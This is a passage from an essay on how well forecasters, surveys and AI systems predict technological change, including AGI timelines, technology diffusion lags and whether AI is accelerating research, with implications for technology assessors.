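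## What tournaments and expert surveys show

Most old forecasts came without probabilities, and historians tend to pick their cases after seeing how things turned out. Forecasting tournaments avoid both problems because the organisers write the questions in advance and participants answer with probabilities. Each question has a closing date and is precise enough for an outsider to judge the outcome. However, few tournaments have run long enough to test foresight over decades.

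### How a tournament scores a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a country will hold an election before 1 July. If it does, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, she scores 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time.

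The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance of an event is 70% expects to score 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain it will happen.

A forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can still get a low score when the events are rare. If the event happens on one question in ten, always answering 0% gives an average score of 0.10. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with simple rules, such as "nothing will change", as well as with one another.

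### World politics over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is best known for testing experts' forecasts of political events one to five years ahead. Even in their own fields, the experts struggled to beat people from other fields. He also asked small groups a few longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, although hardly anyone expected to find skill that far ahead. The last 25-year deadline passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reported the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

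Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. They gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
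|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rule gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change happened. The rule is hard to beat because nobody could have known that share in advance. Lower scores are better, and on nuclear weapons the specialists' score was half the rule's even at 25 years. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else. Forecasters' scores on borders were about a third lower than the rule's at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth lower at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage.

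The nuclear specialists succeeded by distinguishing countries that would test and declare a nuclear weapon from those that would not. In forecasts 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% in cases where a country did so and 9% in cases where it did not. The other forecasters gave averages of 52% and 13%.

So some people could foresee some things 25 years ahead, which sceptics had called impossible. But all the correct nuclear forecasts were about India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, and they admit that they asked easy questions in a placid period of history. The bomb was already more than forty years old in 1988, so the specialists were forecasting who would acquire a familiar technology. That is a different task from foreseeing a new technology or its effects.

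The scores also depend on a single course of history. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack would have been about 28%, so the outcome is weak evidence about whose estimate was closer.

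### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics or "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate on questions that closed within about two years. From June to October they answered questions with dates as late as 2100, explained their reasoning to one another, and could earn money by persuading others.

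According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason. The participants who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how much other people worried about it. Perhaps people look harder for evidence that they are right when no result will soon prove them wrong.

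Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary reasons for the failure to persuade. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. Others would have preferred live conversation to comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The format may therefore explain part of the failure.

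Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers also included near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The largest surprises were in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
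| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. These four mistakes are not independent, though, because language models improved faster than people expected, and that alone would have made all four forecasts inaccurate.

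Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Because forecasters erred in both directions, these results don't show that people generally underestimate the speed of technological change.

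Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was considerably more accurate, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

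The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose forecasts for 2100 to believe. They found almost no correlation between how accurate participants were on the settled questions and how much danger they expected in the long run.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey reaches far more people than a tournament, but respondents usually answer quickly, and nobody scores their forecasts. Unlike members of a Delphi panel, respondents also don't see one another's reasons.

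*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that repeated questions from one in 2022 and got very different answers. Taken together, respondents saw a 50% chance of each development by the date given below.

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

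ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and its success may explain much of the change. But if one year's news can move a forecast by 48 years, respondents to the first survey can't have had firm reasons for the date they gave.

The 2023 survey's dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour are 69 years apart. High-level machine intelligence means that machines can outperform people at every task, while full automation of labour concerns occupations. The gap is surprising because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

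*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), says the later date also depends on the economy putting the machines to use. But Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do all the work, not when employers would adopt them, so the wording of the questions probably explains most of the gap. Perhaps people think of a series of tests when they read "every task" and of nurses and plumbers when they read "every occupation".

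Even when the definition stays the same, asking the question differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved about as much between the surveys, but wording can't explain that change because the questions were similar in both years. Still, an official who quotes "2047" without the question leaves out that other reasonable wordings would have put the date in a different decade.

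The same term can also change its meaning within one document. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming people at every task. In a later chapter, they use an older survey's definition, machines carrying out most professions at least as well as a typical person. Machines would meet this second standard much sooner.

Wording matters even more when the probabilities are small. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public to estimate the probability of human extinction, some as a percentage and others as odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The estimates given as odds were about a million times lower. The two versions of the question came with different examples of familiar risks, which may account for part of the difference.

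### Why the dates moved and why experts disagree

Forecasts made with other methods have also moved earlier. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of work) at about 2070. By early 2026, the median was about 2033. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when computers would have enough power to match human abilities, and her median estimate was about 2050. With updated figures, her method gives about 2030.

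The expected wait for AGI in the Metaculus figures fell from about fifty years to about seven. That doesn't fit critics' long-standing complaint that experts always put AGI 15 to 25 years away.

Sarma and colleagues regard agreement between the methods as stronger evidence than any single method, but this is true only to the extent that the methods are independent. Metaculus users read surveys and models, and everyone reacts to the same new AI systems. Metaculus also has to define AGI precisely enough to settle the question, which makes its target narrower and easier to reach.

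Real-money prediction markets on long-term questions may also tie up a trader's money for decades, and when few people are trading, one rich participant can move the price. The most basic weakness of every method is that nobody has a record of settled AGI forecasts from which to judge whose probabilities to trust.

Clearer definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

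Fisher and Severini trace such disagreements to three questions that technical knowledge can't answer by itself: whether there can be intelligence without biology, how far ahead a prediction should look, and what path technology follows in the long run. On the third, Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, but expects a new one to take over each time, so that overall progress stays exponential. A sceptic could accept his account of existing chips and still doubt that a successor will arrive on time. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

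The persuasion tournament partly supports Fisher and Severini. The participants who were most and least concerned about AI disagreed sharply about extinction but agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term questions. If they had differed mainly over technical facts, they should have disagreed about the next few years too. But technical knowledge made some difference. On the four AI questions with known results, experts had given the actual outcome an average probability of 25%, compared with 10% for superforecasters.

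Fisher and Severini want to count a broader range of people as experts on the future of AI. That seems right for questions about how earlier technologies spread and levelled off, where a historian may know more than a programmer. But historians don't have a track record of AGI forecasts with known outcomes either.

### Forecasts and events up to December 2026

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it contains many dated figures. In it, AI systems take over programming at the start of 2027 and improve themselves to superintelligence by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first nine months with what happened. Progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted.

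The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software, the best score in the scenario rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

The 65% figure also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which mostly kept pace. The graders weighted each category equally so that computing power would not dominate, but if each prediction counts equally, the average rises to 75%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, was more favorable and estimated that the world was only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025.

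If progress continued at 65% of the predicted speed, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The scenario had the leap beginning 21 months after publication and ending after about 32, and dividing both by 0.65 gives about 32 and 49 months. The graders expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, so their own estimate is later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both estimates rest on extrapolating nine months of data several years ahead.

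Researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their personal forecasts to later dates during 2025. They introduced another update in April 2026 with the words "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which suggests that they had moved back towards earlier dates.

In the scenario, the leading company reaches annualized revenue of $55 billion in 2026, nearly three times what OpenAI reached in 2025. A forecaster could be right about revenue but wrong about the scenario's central event, in which AI research speeds itself up until people can no longer follow it. The graders doubted that anyone would know by the end of 2026 whether this acceleration would begin in 2027.

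Other forecasters made a similar mixture of mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people predicted that year's developments less than a year ahead. They overestimated the December score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure.

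The most striking recent jump in AI scores was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, but by November one model had scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The no-change rule, which individual superforecasters failed to beat in the persuasion tournament, would have missed this rise entirely. Extending the trend would hardly have worked either, because the test was too new to have one.

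Mathematics provides a similar case over a longer period. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. A forecast of 81% therefore gets a Brier score of 0.04, and one of 30% gets 0.49. One event can't show that the doubters judged badly, because things with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But together with the results on the Olympiad and ARC-AGI-3, it suggests that many informed people have recently underestimated what AI can do in well-defined tests of reasoning.

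Long records of one-year forecasts are rare. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The fully correct share, 48%, is close to the 45% that Albright's panel judged correct among Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, which looked 33 years ahead. But the share of correct forecasts depends heavily on which predictions forecasters choose to make, and those who look only a year ahead can choose bolder and more specific ones. The similar shares therefore don't show that one year is as hard to foresee as three decades.

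### AI systems as forecasters

If AI systems could forecast better than people, they might help assessors keep up with faster change. In 2024 several researchers said their systems forecast nearly as well as superforecasters. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* why critics rejected many of these results. Some tests had too few questions. Others covered events that the model had already read about in training, or let it search the web and find articles written after the event.

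ForecastBench, an ongoing test, avoids these problems by using only questions about events that have not happened yet. In its summer 2024 results, the combined forecasts of superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096. The best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, almost the same as the median forecast of ordinary people, which scored 0.121. Older models scored above 0.2.

Later models did better. The Forecasting Research Institute gave GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, a score of 0.101, compared with 0.131 for GPT-4 from two years earlier. It adjusted these scores for the difficulty of the questions, so they can't be compared with the 2024 figures. Much stronger models have appeared since. Forecasting has improved along with general ability, so the best of them may already match superforecasters on questions of this kind.

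None of this tests AI systems over long horizons. A ten-year forecast that a model made in 2024 can't be scored until 2034. Old questions are no substitute, because the training data of any recent model includes the answers, such as the fact that North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1997 and then test it on Tetlock's questions, but it would have much less training data than today's models.

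Training a model to forecast decades ahead would be hard for the same reason. Lee and colleagues point out that even short-run outcomes are a noisy training signal, since a well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong by chance, and that some events have few close parallels. Developers can partly make up for this by training on thousands of short-run questions, but nobody has thousands of 25-year questions with known answers.

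### From short-run scores to social effects

A good score on next year's questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict how a technology will affect people over decades, which is what an assessor mostly wants to know. Over a short period, most things stay as they are. In Tetlock's study, borders changed in 10% of cases within five years and 23% within 25, so a forecaster who knew nothing and always predicted no change would have been right 90% of the time over five years and 77% over 25. Someone who answers questions every month can also learn from hundreds of corrections, while someone who forecasts 25 years ahead might live to see the results two or three times.

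Tournament questions also have to be about things that somebody will measure. Open Philanthropy warns that even a precise long-range forecast may become impossible to check, because an agency that collects the figures today may have stopped by the time they are needed. Questions about test scores or prices are much easier to write than questions about whether students trust their teachers less.

More importantly for unforeseen consequences, participants can only forecast effects that the organisers have thought of. The persuasion tournament asked in 2022 when AI would win an Olympiad gold medal. As far as the published results show, it did not ask whether young mathematicians would become reluctant to share unfinished work, an effect some of them reported four years later. A participant could have answered every question perfectly and still had no warning of this. Tournament scores therefore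 can't show how many consequences the organisers missed.

Finally, people can correctly predict a technology and still misjudge when it will matter. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a capable system first exists from the dates when people use it widely and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Most of the AI forecasting questions resolved so far concern what the systems can do, so they test only the computer scientist's kind of forecast.

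The persuasion tournament will soon provide a little evidence about the economist's kind. Its next group of questions will be scored in 2030 and includes the share of people in developed countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. Researchers can then check whether the people who judged AI's abilities best in 2022 were also better at judging its effects on the economy eight years ahead.

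## Whether technological change is in fact getting faster

The worry that foresight is getting worse usually rests on the belief that technology is moving faster. But invention, adoption and social effect can each speed up without the others. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recount that electric power took nearly forty more years to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and learned to organise the work differently. An assessor in 1890 who looked only at inventions would have expected these effects much sooner than they came.

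### How long inventions take to arrive

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given place. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The lags averaged 45 years and were shorter for newer technologies. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Martí Mestieri found an average lag of 42 years across 25 technologies and 139 countries. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo found an average of 41 years across 31 technologies.

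These economists infer when a technology arrived in a country from the shape of its usage curve, which rises steeply at first and more slowly later. If the curve is still bending sharply in 1950, the technology probably arrived not long before. If the bend is long past but the curve is low, the technology came early and people never used it much. The method therefore gives separate estimates of how late the technology arrived and how much people used it.

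| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years | Years until half the countries had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 140 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 77 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 54 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 34 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 59 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 16 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 3 |

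Fink and colleagues fitted a line in which the lag shrinks by about 1.1% with each later year of invention, so it halves about every 62 years. The line gives a lag of about 77 years for a technology invented in 1820, 26 years for one invented in 1920 and 8 years for one invented in 2020.

Part of this fall is an illusion, because the data on 4G end in 2023, only 14 years after the first network opened, and so can't include a lag of twenty years. A country that gets 4G in 2030 will raise the average but isn't counted in it yet. To avoid this problem, we can compare technologies that have all had fifty years to spread. Fifty years after its invention, the telephone had reached fewer than half of the countries in the sample, whereas the mobile phone had reached nearly all of them within 19 years. So inventions do arrive sooner than they did in the nineteenth century, but the newest figures exaggerate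 the difference.

The newest figures have other weaknesses. For inventions since 1990, the lag seems to fall by 5.7% a year, but the only such inventions in the sample are three generations of mobile network, each of which could use some of the previous generation's masts and serve some of its customers. Fink and colleagues also accept estimates that put a technology's arrival up to ten years before its invention. A ten-year error hardly matters for spindles, but it is several times the lag for 4G.

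Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell 78 years after Bell patented the telephone, yet solar power took longer to arrive than the telephone had, probably because of its high price. Electric vehicles, which Fink and colleagues date from a 1973 General Motors prototype, took 37 years. An assessor who expected every new technology to spread as fast as mobile networks would have predicted both decades too early.

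### How much people use them

A country can have a technology but hardly use it. Fink and colleagues' main estimate is that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. A regression that separates the two groups more sharply gives 44%. Among inventions from before 1990, the gap in use was wider for more recent ones, even though poorer countries were getting them sooner. Effects that depend on heavy use, such as traffic jams, can therefore appear long after a country gets its first car.

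The gap has closed on the three mobile networks, and developing economies even score 135% on 4G. But the 4G figures count people who live within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can connect to it, so they are better evidence of where companies have built masts than of how people live.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrink by about 4% a year, which halves them in 17 years. Convergence has been three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

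The distinction between having a technology and using it also matters for AI. In August 2024, about two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults were using generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years, but they were expensive, while chatbots were free to try. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that most people who used generative AI did so too seldom for it to account for more than 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They think AI adoption may have been slower than computer adoption when measured by hours of use instead of number of users.

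AI has spread much further since then. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Those weekly users are roughly one in eight people, less than four years after ChatGPT came out. People also seem to use it more over time. Six months after opening an account, they were using it about 50% more each day than in their first month, and for twice as many kinds of task. This comparison overstates the change if it leaves out people who stopped using it.

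AI was already common in some work by the time of the 2024 survey. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of 30 million contributions to software projects. The analysis found that by the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were using AI to write about a third of new functions (small units of a program). Less experienced programmers used AI most, but only experienced ones became more productive. So even an accurate count of hours would be a poor guide to AI's effects.

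AI has probably reached more people in its first four years than any technology in Fink and colleagues' table did. It is much less certain that AI has also changed people's work faster, and the number of users doesn't measure that.

### The case that invention has slowed

Figures on invention for most of the last century suggest that technological change has not been getting faster. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared the number of researchers in a field with the progress they made. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and chips kept improving at a steady pace only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

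Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort across the American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth that each unit of effort produces has fallen by a factor of 41. Together, these estimates imply that the economy's underlying growth rate is a little over half what it was in the 1930s.

Robert Gordon made the historical case for a slowdown in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He relied on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, which economists use as a rough measure of innovation. Its growth in the United States was about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. Growth rose to about 1.0% in the decade of the internet boom, then fell to 0.4% between 2004 and 2014. Gordon argued that the great inventions of the century before 1970 changed life in ways that can happen only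 once, such as bringing running water and electric light into homes.

The British economist John Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), came to a similar view after finding a copy of the Hudson Institute's 1967 forecasts, which Albright's panel later scored. The forecasters had projected the historical pace of innovation forward. Kay thought this led them to expect far more change outside electronics than occurred. They predicted personal flying platforms, undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities. In 1939 people crossed the Atlantic by liner. Thirty years later they crossed by jet in six hours, and after another thirty years the flight still took six hours. Kay suspected that the exceptional progress in electronics had led people to misjudge how fast other technologies were changing.

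A list of unfulfilled hopes is weak evidence of a slowdown because it can't include inventions that nobody hoped for. Hibernation may also have been a foolish forecast in any decade. Some items that Kay counted as failures were only late. Battery-powered cars are now common, and drugs such as semaglutide give many people the effective control of appetite that he wished for.

The productivity figures are harder to dismiss. Defenders of the "new economy" of the 1990s said official statistics missed improvements in quality. Kay replied that the statistics had always missed some of these improvements, so the defenders had to show that the error had become much larger.

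Slow productivity growth is only partly reassuring for an assessor, because a technology can add little to output and still have large unforeseen effects. Replacing one refrigerant with another added almost nothing to American growth in the 1930s, but it damaged the ozone layer. Gordon and Kay give good reasons to doubt that invention in general was accelerating before AI, but their figures don't show whether surprises were becoming rarer.

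### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that new ideas get harder to find as a field advances, but argue that fast enough growth in the number of researchers would offset this for a while, and that AI could provide that growth. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply is growing about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets ten times cheaper each year and the stock of computers to run it on grows 2.5-fold.

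Even growth this fast makes little difference while AI's share of research is tiny. If AI supplies 0.1% of all research effort, a 25-fold increase in a year adds only about 2.4% to the total. After another year at that rate, AI would supply over a third of the total. Once it supplies half, the total grows about 13-fold in the following year. An assessor who judged the danger by how much AI had already sped up science might see almost no effect and then, perhaps two years later, a very large one.

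MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years to fit a century of progress at the recent rate into that decade. This figure allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. They raise it to about 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment as well. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows five-fold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

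The estimates leave so wide a margin that the argument depends much less on their exact figures than on whether AI can replace human researchers in nearly all their thinking. If people still have to do some essential part of the work, a million-fold increase in the rest may achieve little. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could choose experiments far more carefully and reuse old data, and that technology could advance by a century's worth on average without every field speeding up. In 2025 they thought AI would probably match human research effort within two decades, and possibly much sooner.

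They also consider whether AI could keep improving its own software without more computers. Progress would reinforce itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance. They estimate about an even chance that progress would accelerate.

### How far AI is speeding up AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that AI agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

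Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise may come from researchers' choices about what to delegate. If researchers learned which tasks agents are good at and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents did not improve. The figures would understate the improvement if researchers instead gave the agents harder work each month.

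People were still supplying most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, one of them credited the company's coding agent with key insights, and another said an idea started working well only after the agent suggested a change.

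OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on the company's own index of ability, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI had measured 14 points a year since late 2024 on its own index. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but the two indexes combine different tests, so the difference could mean very little.

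The evidence from Anthropic is stronger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

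METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but with great uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) lists further reservations. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Staff using the newest model said they worked about twelve times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence, because people can finish tasks faster without the company's models improving any faster.

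Commentators drew opposite conclusions from these reports. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz took METR's result to mean that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued that agents' performance on real work was falling further behind the scenario. He calculated that if agents must succeed 80% of the time, they can handle tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were more than thirty times as long.

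The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because METR measured how fast scores rise, while Naam's main figures concern how long a task agents can finish reliably. At OpenAI, the success rate falls from 80% to about half as tasks get roughly ten times as long, so the task length reported depends heavily on the success threshold. A 46% success rate is useful if a researcher can quickly see when the work is wrong, but not if checking it takes as long as doing it. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work often contains mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

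Naam raises two other objections to reading METR's figure as the speed of the whole field. First, some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. Second, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, so AI may account for less of it than METR supposed.

On balance, AI research at the leading companies seems to be speeding up, partly because of AI. A doubling of the pace is plausible for one company over one year. That is far less than the tenfold acceleration of all technology that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, but a few years ago there was no such speedup to measure.

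### What slows an invention down

Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of AI research has little direct bearing on AI's effects. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, people have to change their habits to use it, and organisations have to change their rules and structure. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades, even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

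They think the limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than twenty years because nobody could let them crash millions of times.

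AI should be able to avoid these limits more easily in software than in most fields, because programmers adopted it early and can test most programs with little effort. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. The figures below are for people who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

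| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For example, suppose that finished software depends equally on code C and review R, both starting at 1, so that output is (½C<sup>−3</sup> + ½R<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>. If the amount of review stays the same, twice as much code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by about 26%, which is roughly the most that any amount of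 code can add.

The estimate covers tools that people used between 2022 and 2026. If AI learns to review code as well as a person does, people will be needed at a different stage, or perhaps at none. MacAskill and Moorhouse could therefore accept every figure in the study and still expect the explosion later.

The last stage may be the hardest to automate because it depends on people deciding to use something. On four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them. Either way, horizon scanners have more new products to look through, but no more of them matter.

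Repairing software also depends on people at the last stage. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. But the kernel's maintainers still have to decide whether to trust each patch, and every user has to install it.

### How much time assessors would have

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, assessors will usually have years to study AI in each industry as people adopt it, as they did with earlier technologies. They could see how AI works out in hospitals before deciding about its use in courts. But ten years' worth of inventions will arrive in one year if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right.

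Faster invention and faster adoption would cause assessors different problems. If people invent ten times as many technologies a year but adopt each at the old speed, assessors have ten times as many to study but just as long to study each one. The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports in 23 years, or about 33 a year. At ten times the workload, it would have needed to produce about 330 a year. More staff, or AI that does part of the analysis, could solve that problem. If the number of inventions stays the same but each spreads ten times as fast, more staff won't help much, because some evidence takes years to appear.

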